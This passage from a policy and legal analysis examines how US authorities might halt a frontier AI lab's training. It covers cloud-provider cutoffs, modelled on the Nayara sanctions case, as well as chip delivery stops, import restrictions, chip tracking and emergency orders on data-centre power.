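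Suppose an agency tested a model, documented a dangerous capability, showed the lab its findings and applied the same standard to every competitor. A lab that had criticized the government could still allege retaliation, but it would struggle to prove that the agency would have acted differently if the lab had kept quiet. The D.C. Circuit's majority would probably defer to the agency's assessment. The majority's focus on what a product does, whatever the company's motives, also suits a dispute about safety, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer means well.

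Officials would have to compile the record supporting a decision before announcing it. Lin contrasted the Pentagon's single business day with an immigration case in which an agency had taken six weeks to reconsider a policy, long enough to satisfy the Supreme Court. A lab could finish training a dangerous model in six weeks, so officials would need to start testing early or rely on an emergency power.

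The remedy might differ too. When a court finds only a procedural error, it can leave the measure in force while the agency reconsiders it. The D.C. Circuit did this in August with Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. Courts have also left unlawful decisions in place when canceling them would cause serious harm, such as blackouts. A lab might win its case against a badly prepared safety order and still have to keep its training run stopped while the agency redid the order.

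Even if Michael's memorandum had been accurate in every detail about the danger, Hegseth would still have had no authority to tell Amazon to stop renting computers to Anthropic, because no statute gave him that power.

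## Making cloud providers drop a customer

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner and a large customer, four days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft believed the law required it to act, whereas the cloud companies that kept supplying Anthropic in early 2026 had only the Pentagon's threat to consider. The United States also has sanctions laws, but they are poorly suited to use against an American lab.

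### Twelve days in July 2025

Nayara runs India's third-biggest refinery and about 6,600 fuel stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. On July 18, the EU included Nayara in a new round of sanctions over the war in Ukraine, and Microsoft then suspended Nayara employees' Outlook email and Teams accounts.

Accounts differ on the date of the suspension. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cites a Reuters report that the services stopped "last Tuesday", which would be July 22. Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* (2025) also places the suspension that week. Rediff (2025) gives Monday, July 28, but a judge was already dealing with Nayara's case that day, so July 22 is more likely.

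| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The EU imposes sanctions on Nayara | |
| July 22 (probably) | Microsoft suspends its services | 4 |
| July 28 | Nayara announces its lawsuit, and the Delhi High Court notifies Microsoft | 6 |
| July 30, 10 am | Microsoft restores the services | 2 |

Microsoft reconnected Nayara without a court order. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara accused Microsoft of breaching their contract and asked for urgent relief. Microsoft restored the services before the next hearing, and the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition and return to court if the problem recurred. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025), Microsoft said it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU.

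Nayara blamed the suspension on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. EU sanctions name the target, and everyone subject to EU law then has to work out which dealings to stop. Shipowners and oil traders were also avoiding Nayara at the time. A government using this method against a lab wouldn't need a complete list of the lab's suppliers, but some suppliers might cut off more than the law required, and others less.

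Nayara also lost access to its own data despite holding fully paid licenses, according to its statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for temporary email, but Rediff couldn't retrieve old messages from Microsoft's cloud. The refinery kept running at a reduced rate, which Hydrocarbon Processing attributes to a shortage of fuel storage and to vessel owners who wanted to end their contracts.

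### SAP held out for 14 months

SAP, a German business software company, suspended its support for Nayara around July 24, 2025. Nayara lost maintenance for its main business software and the keys it needed to modify SAP's code. It sued in September to regain the access it had before July 24, according to an order of the Delhi High Court (2025).

The Delhi High Court at first refused Nayara urgent relief. SAP's lawyer argued that its officials would be jailed in Germany if they restored the services (Bar and Bench, *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*). On September 21, 2026, Justice Vikas Mahajan ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to resume all support immediately. The contract gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules, and Mahajan thought SAP had probably breached it. He also treated the subsidiary as separate from its German parent and gave weight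 to Nayara's role in meeting about 8% of India's energy needs (Business Standard, *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services*, 2026). On November 18, Amar Ujala (2026) reported an order for the support to continue.

### What carries over to an American lab

Nayara could ask an Indian court to set aside a European rule, but an American lab would be suing in a US court over a US order. If the order was lawful, a contract claim against Amazon would probably fail because Amazon would have had no choice but to comply, so the lab would have to challenge the order itself.

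The SAP ruling is more relevant to machines abroad. If Washington told Amazon to disconnect a lab everywhere, a foreign court could order Amazon's local subsidiary to keep serving the lab, as Mahajan did with SAP India.

Office software is also a poor comparison for a training cluster. Microsoft could restore email accounts in a morning and had little revenue at stake. A provider that disconnects a frontier lab may lose billions of dollars a year and will want to rent the idle chips to someone else. If it does, the lab can't simply return when the order ends. But a cutoff would disrupt a lab's main work more than it did Nayara's, because a lab can't train a model without chips, whereas Nayara could still refine oil without Outlook.

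### Why sanctions law fits a US lab badly

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the closest American counterpart to the EU's sanctions law. Once the president has declared a national emergency, the government can block a company's property and forbid others to deal with the company. If a frontier lab were validly placed on the US sanctions list, its cloud providers would have to drop it at once.

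The Institute for Law & AI explains that the act has two conditions a domestic lab would rarely meet. The threat must originate "in whole or in substantial part outside the United States", and the transactions must involve a foreign country or national. An American company that trains a model in Ohio on Amazon's machines appears to meet neither condition.

The government could argue that foreign spies might steal the weights, but that is a better reason to keep foreigners out than to stop the training. It could also point to foreign shareholders, such as SoftBank in OpenAI's case. Courts have sometimes read the foreign interest test broadly. In December 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, a Muslim charity incorporated in Illinois, and a federal appeals court declined to lift the freeze because the money was meant to benefit people abroad. The government would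 have a much weaker case against a lab with a foreign minority shareholder. The exemption for informational materials, which was a problem for any use of IEEPA against Fable 5, would probably matter less here, because rented chips aren't information.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, holding six to three that the power to "regulate" imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't include tariffs. The ruling left the act's power to prohibit transactions in place, so it doesn't directly rule out a cloud cut-off. But the majority refused to find a vast economic power in general wording that no earlier president had used that way. A president who used a sanctions law to stop a domestic industry would face the same objection.

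### Other laws that reach a cloud provider

The Defense Production Act doesn't require a foreign threat. It lets the government give a contract a priority rating, and the supplier must then fill it before unrated orders. The Institute for Law & AI mentions a proposal to claim cloud computing this way in a crisis. In principle, officials could place rated orders large enough to push a lab off a provider's machines, but they would have to pay for the computing and have a defense use for it. Displacing all the computing Anthropic used to develop models in early 2026 could have cost over $1.5 billion a month, based on Anthropic's own spending. The act protects suppliers from liability for obeying such an order, as long as Congress has kept the relevant powers in force.

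Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in a declared national emergency, close any device that emits radio waves in a certain range and could serve as a navigational aid over more than five miles. This may technically cover many servers, though perhaps not those that communicate over optical fiber. The institute found no instance of this power being used and thinks it is unlikely to be used for AI.

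Third, the government could use conditions in federal contracts to forbid its contractors from doing business with labs that ignore specified safety rules. The institute calls this approach novel and aggressive but likely to survive in court. It resembles Defense Secretary Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, except that it would rest on a published rule and apply to every lab. The institute may be too optimistic, since several appeals courts ruled against President Biden when he used the same procurement law to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated.

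None of these laws was written to let an official order Amazon to disconnect an American customer because of what that customer is training. Congress would have to pass a new law to give such an order a secure legal basis.

### Three proposals, mostly about foreigners

Commerce proposed a customer identification rule for cloud providers in January 2024. Providers would have to verify who their foreign customers were and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a powerful model usable for cyberattacks. Commerce could restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreign customers, but the rule would not let it cut off an American lab.

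The rule relied on Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and on an order Trump signed in 2021. Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

Rozenshtein explains that the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology over a network. A Chinese company that rented advanced chips in an American data center might then need a license, even though no chip left the country. If the final wording covered foreigners working in the United States, the Commerce Department could also restrict a lab's foreign staff, but not their American colleagues.

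S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), is the only one of the three that would impose a duty on data center owners whoever their customers are. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024. It would require owners of very large AI data centers to report each center's location and owner to a new office in the Commerce Department. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or between about 25,000 and 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the type of arithmetic counted.

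The bill would also have required cloud companies and chip sellers to check their foreign customers, including who ultimately owned them and where they would use the product. The office could have forbidden a lab to release a dangerous model, and anyone who knowingly released it anyway could have faced up to ten years in prison. Other violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. But the office couldn't have stopped a training run, and no cloud company would have had to drop a customer.

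| Proposal | What a provider would have to do | Customers affected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification rule | Verify identities, report large training runs, restrict accounts if ordered | Foreign | Proposed in January 2024; no final rule has appeared |
| Remote Access Security Act | Obtain a license before giving access to controlled technology, where Commerce requires one | Foreign | Passed the House in January 2026; not known to have passed the Senate |
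| S. 5616 | Report large data centers; check customers' identities | All for data center reports; foreign for identity checks | Lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended |

The reports under S. 5616 would still help officials enforce a later halt, because they would know where the largest data centers were, though not which lab was using them.

### What the contracts allow

A provider that wants to cooperate may not need a law to drop a customer. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately if the customer's use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. Amazon can also terminate the agreement to comply with the law or a government request, and that wording is broad enough to cover a phone call from an official.

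Google's standard terms are somewhat narrower. Google normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a violation of its usage policy, but it can suspend service immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires it to. Under Microsoft's terms, the company can suspend service for breaches of its usage policy, among other reasons, but generally only the part of the service concerned. Microsoft can also change or end a service if a government requirement conflicts with the service or makes it hard to provide.

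Frontier labs rent hundreds of thousands of chips under negotiated contracts rather than standard terms. These contracts are mostly confidential, and the published details are largely about money. For example, OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. A customer of that size has probably negotiated limits on when the provider can suspend service, and compensation if it does so without justification.

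A cloud company that acted on an informal request could therefore face a very large claim. A binding order would give the company a defense, and a statute could protect it expressly, as the Defense Production Act does. The statute would also need to settle whether a lab still owes payments that don't depend on use, like many of Anthropic's, while the machines are off.

### What a provider can see

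In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues made the main case for using cloud companies to regulate AI. They proposed that providers secure their computing infrastructure, keep records, check what large customers are doing and enforce the rules. In 2023, Heim and Janet Egan had proposed identity checks for the largest cloud customers.

The idea depends on a provider being able to recognize a large training run without reading the customer's code or data. Its billing records already contain most of what it needs for an estimate. The total number of operations in a run is roughly

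C = N × P × u × t

where N is the number of chips, P is the maximum speed of each chip, u is the share of that speed the job achieves, and t is the running time in seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a format common in training. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. S. 5616 used that figure as its threshold for a frontier model. The provider knows N, P and t, and it can set u to 1 to get an upper limit.

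It is harder to know what the operations are for. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular rhythm, and relatively little traffic leaves the building. A service for users has more outside traffic, which rises and falls with the time of day. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because it is a form of training that also involves running the model.

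A lab could also disguise its traffic or split the work among several providers so that each saw only part of it. An agency that collected reports from all the providers could add up the parts. For now, a provider can tell that a customer is running a very large computation, and often what it probably is, but a lab could dispute the finding. Monitoring software might settle such disputes, but Barnett and colleagues found that it wasn't ready in 2025.

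### What a provider can switch off

The provider's quickest step is to revoke the lab's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that its staff and software use to control the machines. This takes minutes, but jobs already running may continue. The provider would then have to stop those jobs through its own management software, disconnect the network, or power down the machines. It can power them down even if the lab has rented a whole building and installed its own software, as long as the provider still operates the site.

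If the government only wanted to stop training, the provider might leave the power on and divide the network so that only small groups of chips could communicate. The lab should still be able to serve its models, because running one copy takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. Nobody appears to have tried dividing the network against an unwilling lab, and it wouldn't stop smaller experiments or the parts of reinforcement learning that can run separately.

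A provider would have to lock a lab's storage before cutting off its chips, much as Microsoft locked Nayara out of its data. Otherwise, the lab could copy its latest checkpoint and resume the run elsewhere. A checkpoint, which labs save regularly, is a copy of the model and the other numbers needed to continue training from that point. For a model with a trillion weights, it might take up 15 terabytes, which a lab could send over a 100-gigabit connection in about 20 minutes. Locking the storage would still fail if the lab already kept copies at another site.

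A four-day delay, like the one between the EU's sanctions and Microsoft's suspension, would leave far too much time for copying. To prevent it, a government would have to serve its orders on all the providers at the same time and keep them secret until then. Chinese officials could try this by telephone, but American officials would need a legal basis for both the secrecy and the cut-off.

### A lab with three providers and one site of its own

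Suppose a lab has the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, about as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. It rents 500,000 from provider A, 300,000 from B and 200,000 from C, and it owns a site with the remaining 200,000. For simplicity, each group of chips is in one place. The lab wants to train a model using 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in S. 5616. Its chips run at 40% of their maximum speed.

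| Providers that have complied | H100 equivalents left | Share left | Largest single site | Time to train the model there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200,000 | 100% | 500,000 | 58 days |
| A | 700,000 | 58% | 300,000 | 96 days |
| A and B | 400,000 | 33% | 200,000 | 145 days |
| A, B and C | 200,000 | 17% | 200,000 | 145 days |

After A complies, the lab loses 42% of its computing but can still finish the model in a little over three months by using all of B's chips. After B also complies, the lab can train at its own site and serve customers from C.

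The third cut-off forces the lab to choose between training and serving customers, because both now need the same 200,000 chips. If the lab chooses training, the run takes no longer than before. A lab with enough cash might stop serving customers for five months. Its own site could also produce a model just above the threshold in S. 5616 about every two weeks.

The example leaves out the difficulty the lab would face if its chips were of different types, since software written for Google's chips needs work before it runs on Nvidia's. It also leaves out the lab's chance to rent from a fourth provider. To prevent that, the government would have to forbid every provider from accepting the lab as a customer, as the EU's sanctions did with Nayara.

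Ordering a cloud company to drop the lab would not stop the 200,000 chips that the lab owns and operates itself. The government would have to order the lab to switch them off, or find another supplier that could shut them down.

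## Stopping chip deliveries: the US letter to Nvidia and China's orders to buyers

A lab that owns its data center doesn't need a cloud provider, but it still needs a chip supplier. The US and Chinese governments have both interrupted chip supplies. In April 2025, the US Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. A few months later, Chinese regulators began telling Chinese companies not to buy it. American officials were trying to slow a rival and Chinese officials wanted their own chipmakers to grow, but neither government wanted an AI halt.

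### The H20 letter

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market and made it slow enough to comply with the export limits of October 2023. On April 9, 2025, Commerce told Nvidia in an "is informed" letter that it now needed a license to sell the chip in China. Commerce sent Anthropic the same kind of letter 14 months later. On April 14, 2025, Commerce told Nvidia that the license requirement would last indefinitely.

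The public learned of the letter when Nvidia disclosed it to investors. The requirement covered exports to China and to any company with a Chinese parent. It also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads its own memory) or interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips), so Nvidia couldn't avoid the rule by selling nearly the same product under a new name. The government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

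Nvidia at first expected charges of about $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, and it couldn't ship another $2.5 billion.

The H20s already in China kept working, and Commerce could not stop them by refusing to license new ones. Reuters quoted a policy group that believed Tencent had installed some of these chips at a site for training a large model, very likely in breach of earlier US rules on supercomputers.

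On July 14, 2025, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licenses after all. Commerce issued the first ones in August, after Nvidia agreed to give up 15% of its revenue from the sales. Restarting the supply took longer than stopping it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said TSMC had moved its H20 production lines to other products and that making chips from scratch could take nine months.

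By then Nvidia also had trouble finding buyers. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it sold only about $50 million worth of H20s.

### How China discouraged its own buyers

Chinese regulators began objecting to the H20 within weeks of the American reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which reportedly angered officials in Beijing. The regulators mostly gave informal instructions, so the record consists of a few public announcements and many press reports based on unnamed sources.

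| Date | Step | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| July 31, 2025 | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summons Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 | Published |
| August 2025 | Regulators urge companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work | Press reports |
| September 15, 2025 | The market regulator announces a preliminary finding that Nvidia broke antitrust law | Published |
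| September 2025 | The CAC tells companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China | Press reports |
| October 2025 | Customs officers tighten checks on Nvidia chips at major ports | Press reports |
| November 2025 | Officials tell state-funded data centers to use only domestic chips | Press reports |
| January 2026 | Customs officials tell import agents that the H200, a more powerful chip, may not enter | Press reports |
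| July 2026 | The government considers letting companies buy H200s | Press reports |
| September 2026 | The industry ministry asks companies how many RTX PRO 5500 chips they plan to buy | Press reports |

Neither published step banned anyone from buying chips. The purchase bans, the customs checks and the rule for state-funded data centers are known only from news reports, though several news organizations described similar instructions. Nvidia's tiny H20 sales are consistent with those reports but don't prove them, because few customers had licenses yet and Nvidia also blamed stronger Chinese competitors.

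The rule for state-funded data centers was the most severe, and the only measure in either country that would have required removing installed chips. Reuters reported that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

Washington had meanwhile relaxed its own rules. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case the next month. Chinese officials blocked the chip at customs and then, according to later reports, approved some purchases with conditions. The restrictions were evidently still in place in July, when *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Beijing might allow 200,000 H200s, less than half what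 companies had requested. If this is right, the companies had gone without chips they badly wanted because officials told them to.

By September the industry ministry had told some companies it intended to approve purchases of another product, the RTX PRO 5500, a chip for high-end professional computers, according to a report by The Information relayed in ChinaTechNews' *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Reuters couldn't verify the report.

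Chinese officials were managing purchases product by product, and perhaps company by company, and could loosen the limits with another message. An instruction that names one chip model does not cover the next one, whereas Commerce had defined the H20 restriction by performance.

China's orders to buyers would be easier to adapt to a domestic halt than the American letter, since Chinese officials were already addressing their own companies. But the orders were meant to replace Nvidia's chips with those of Huawei and other Chinese makers. To stop the country's AI computing from growing, Beijing would also have to tell those makers to stop deliveries, after spending years helping them expand. Even then, Chinese labs would still have the chips they rent abroad.

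### When the seller stops by itself

In November 2026, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was changing the company's market. A scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy had also made Congress more interested in limiting chip sales, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

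Later that month, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, where cloud companies could buy the servers and rent them to Chinese customers. ChinaTechNews' *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says Dell and Supermicro then told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would block their orders.

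Dell and Supermicro are separate companies, but both relayed Nvidia's instruction. If Nvidia agreed to stop deliveries to an American lab, it could probably do so the same way, without the government contacting each server maker. However, Nvidia could not stop the supply of Google's or Amazon's own chips, and Anthropic uses both.

### Export law stops at the border

Commerce could not use the H20 letter as a model for stopping deliveries inside the United States, because Nvidia exports nothing when it sells chips to Oracle for a data center in Texas. The deemed export rule doesn't help either, since it covers technology and source code but not finished chips.

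Export law does affect an earlier stage of production, because Nvidia has to send its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which counts as an export of technology. Commerce could require a license for those transfers, which would delay future chips but not the ones TSMC already knows how to make. Commerce has also written to TSMC directly, reportedly ordering it in November 2024 to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. A similar letter might forbid TSMC from sending finished chips to the Taiwanese companies that build them into servers for American labs.

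Nobody is known to have tried this, and a court would probably ask why Commerce was using a law on foreign access to keep chips from Americans. A delivery stop aimed at China could even help American labs, because it would free factory capacity for chips they can buy.

### What the Defense Production Act was written to do

The Defense Production Act (DPA) applies inside the United States, including to ordinary sales between American companies. Its key provision, Section 101 (*Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code), lets the president put defense orders first and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense.

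During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers, according to Lawfare. Some civilian factories received less metal than they wanted, so the act has kept supplies from private buyers before, though the aim was to provide metal for weapons.

The law still reflects that aim. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. A president could probably make the first finding about AI chips, but the second would be hard to make if the government had no use for the chips it was withholding.

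If the Pentagon wanted 50,000 chips for a new data center, the president could make Nvidia deliver those first, and could perhaps reserve part of its output for the military. Once Nvidia had filled the order, the government would have no obvious reason under the act to stop it from delivering the remaining chips to other buyers.

Commerce's regulations go further than this example suggests. They provide for an "allocation directive", which can require a company to stop making an item or forbid it to use particular materials. A government might also argue that a dangerous model would threaten the power grid or the banks, since the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. But stopping deliveries to reduce supply wouldn't qualify, because the regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders can't secure enough supply for defense or would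 cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy.

The original act gave the government the power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The president can no longer use the act to seize a lab's chips.

### Whether the act is in force

As of December 5, 2026, the DPA is in force, but most of its powers expire on December 11. Those powers lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived them until January 30, 2026, then used the annual defense bill to extend them to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress later moved the date to December 11 in a stopgap spending law, which the president signed on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

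H.R. 7688 would extend the act to September 2031, and a House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. It would also restrict the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That restriction may not limit a president much, because presidents often declare national emergencies. Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed the same 2031 date without the new conditions.

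If the act lapses again, the government can't issue new orders under Section 101. The law firm Haynes Boone points out that contracts and other obligations companies entered into under the act before the lapse would continue. An order forbidding Nvidia to deliver chips isn't clearly such an obligation, so a delivery stop might end on the expiry date even if the president wanted to keep it.

### Stopping chips at the port

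TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the United States could restrict imports. TSMC has also started making Nvidia chips in Arizona. The first wafer from there, which Nvidia showed in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Most of that memory comes from South Korea.

An import restriction would cover Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. A ban on sales might miss Google's and Amazon's chips, because a company that installs its own chips in its own data center isn't selling them.

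| Law | What the government must show | Time before it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Imports threaten to impair national security | Up to 270 days to investigate, 90 for the president to decide and 15 to carry out the decision |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | An unusual and extraordinary threat arising largely abroad | None, once the president declares an emergency |
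| Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 | A foreign government's unfair trade practice | Usually up to 12 months to investigate |
| Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 | An unfair practice in importing, usually patent infringement | Typically more than a year |

Section 232 looks the most usable. Jimmy Carter used it to ban Iranian oil imports completely in 1979, and Ronald Reagan did the same with Libyan oil in 1982. The full procedure can take just over a year, but the government has already completed it for semiconductors. Lutnick opened the investigation in April 2025 and sent his report to the president that December. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips but exempted those going to American data centers.

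A president could try to amend that decision without a new investigation. A federal appeals court has allowed later changes to Section 232 measures when they pursue the original goal, which in this case was to reduce America's dependence on foreign chips and encourage production at home. Importers would argue in court that keeping chips from American data centers because of what labs might do with them is a different goal.

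IEEPA would be faster, and it fits imports better than cloud contracts because a shipment from Taiwan plainly involves a foreign country. But it still requires a threat that arises mainly abroad, and a model that an American company is training in Ohio isn't one. Sections 301 and 337 require misconduct by a foreign government or an importer, and a halt wouldn't involve any.

Customs officers also couldn't touch chips that were already in American warehouses or waiting for installation.

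### How fast the installed chips would disappear

A successful delivery stop freezes the number of chips in the country, and after that the stock shrinks only as they fail. If C₀ is the number running on the day of the order and f is the share that fails each year, the number left after t years is

C(t) = C₀ (1 − f)^t

Meta reported in 2024 that faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have such a fault in a year. This probably overstates permanent losses, since technicians can fix some faults with a restart or a repair.

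Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. This example assumes that a lab with 1.2 million H100 equivalents would have grown at the same pace if chip deliveries had continued.

| | Day of the order | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries continue | 1.2 million | 4.0 million | 13.1 million |
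| Deliveries stop, 9% fail each year | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | 1.0 million |
| Deliveries stop, but the lab first installs chips it already has | 1.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.4 million |

After two years without deliveries, the lab would still have more than 80% of its original chips, though less than a tenth of the number it would otherwise have had. Even if chips failed twice as often, two-thirds of the original chips would be left. Owners would also keep using old chips that they would normally retire.

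The last row assumes that only 69% of the lab's chips are running when the order arrives, which was Epoch AI's estimate for Google at the end of 2025. In that case, the lab would be running more chips two years later than on the day deliveries stopped. To prevent this, a government would have to ban installing chips as well as delivering them. It would also have to decide whether replacement parts count as deliveries.

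The growth rate is the least certain part of the calculation. Electricity shortages could slow the lab's expansion even without an order, and stopping chip deliveries would then make less difference.

### A run that has already started

In the earlier example of a 58-day training run on 500,000 H100s, about 1.5% of the chips would fail at Meta's failure rate, and the run would finish roughly half a day late. A lab with a few spare machines would hardly notice. A delivery stop therefore can't interrupt a run that already has its chips or prevent the lab from starting another of the same size afterwards.

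Stopping deliveries has a large effect on later, bigger runs. Suppose the lab wants to train a model with 10^28 operations, ten times as many, and starts a year after the order. If it had kept receiving chips, it could finish in about 73 days using everything it owned. With deliveries stopped, it would need about 265 days, or 183 if it had first installed its backlog. It would also have to stop serving customers throughout. Some labs would give up on the project, while others would look for chips elsewhere. A rich lab could rent machines from companies that had bought them for something else.

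Labs also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, after one year the lab's 1.1 million remaining chips could do as much as about 3 million using the methods available on the day of the order. This progress might slow because researchers need computing for their experiments, but it wouldn't stop.

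### Locating chips and switching them off

A supplier could stop a run already under way if it could disable the chips remotely. Congress is considering a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to help catch smugglers who take advanced chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow location checks through data center inspections, company statements or signals from the chips.

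In the last method, a chip replies to a message from a computer at a known place. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. This can show that a chip hasn't gone from Texas to Shanghai, but not which building it is in or whether it is training a model.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that they could meet them.

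The bill is close to passing. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip export bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but Congress hasn't voted on the final package. The tracking or inventory requirement would apply to advanced chips shipped abroad, so the government would learn nothing from it about chips in American data centers. Faisal also reports that Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

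Extending the tracking to American buildings, if Congress did so, would only help inspectors find the machines. Remote disabling would let Nvidia stop chips it had sold years earlier, but the company opposes it. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or back doors and shouldn't have any, since hackers could exploit them. Reber cited the Clipper Chip as a warning, as critics of the AI Kill Switch Act did a year later.

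Nvidia wrote this a few days after the CAC, citing American proposals for tracking chips, summoned it to explain whether the H20 had a back door. The CAC published no evidence of one, but the suspicion gave Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. If Washington required a remote off switch in exported chips, foreign buyers would have a much stronger reason to avoid them. Requiring the switch only in chips for American data centers would avoid that problem, though American buyers might object just as strongly.

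Another problem is that labs already have millions of chips without such a switch. Nvidia might be able to add one to some of them through a software update, but the lab would have to install it. Otherwise the switch would have to come in new chips, which a government that had stopped deliveries would be blocking.

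## Cutting electricity to a running US data center

Chips stop working when they lose power, no matter who made or owns them. A government might therefore cut the electricity to a data center that it couldn't stop through a cloud provider or a chip company. In 2026, the US Energy Department issued more than a dozen orders that let grid operators move data centers off grid power. But those orders were meant to prevent blackouts, and the computers could keep running on backup generators.

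### What the 2026 emergency orders allowed

The department acted under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), the section lets the energy secretary require almost any temporary change to how the power system operates, once the secretary determines that an emergency exists. Emergencies include a sudden increase in demand and a shortage of electricity, fuel or power plants.

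On January 24, as Winter Storm Fern threatened the Texas grid, ERCOT, which operates most of that grid, asked for a federal order. Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* the same day. He found that demand had jumped unexpectedly and that electricity and power plants were in short supply, and he authorized ERCOT to direct data centers and other large industrial and commercial customers to run their backup generation. ERCOT could do this only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 energy emergency alert, the stage at which utilities start cutting off ordinary customers. The order exempted backup generators at hospitals, 911 call centers, water plants and similar facilities, and it expired after three days.

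A data center could obey this order without turning off any chips by switching to its own generators. When PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C., applied for a similar order during a hot spell in May, it wanted to direct data centers to use their own generators "rather than grid power", according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026).

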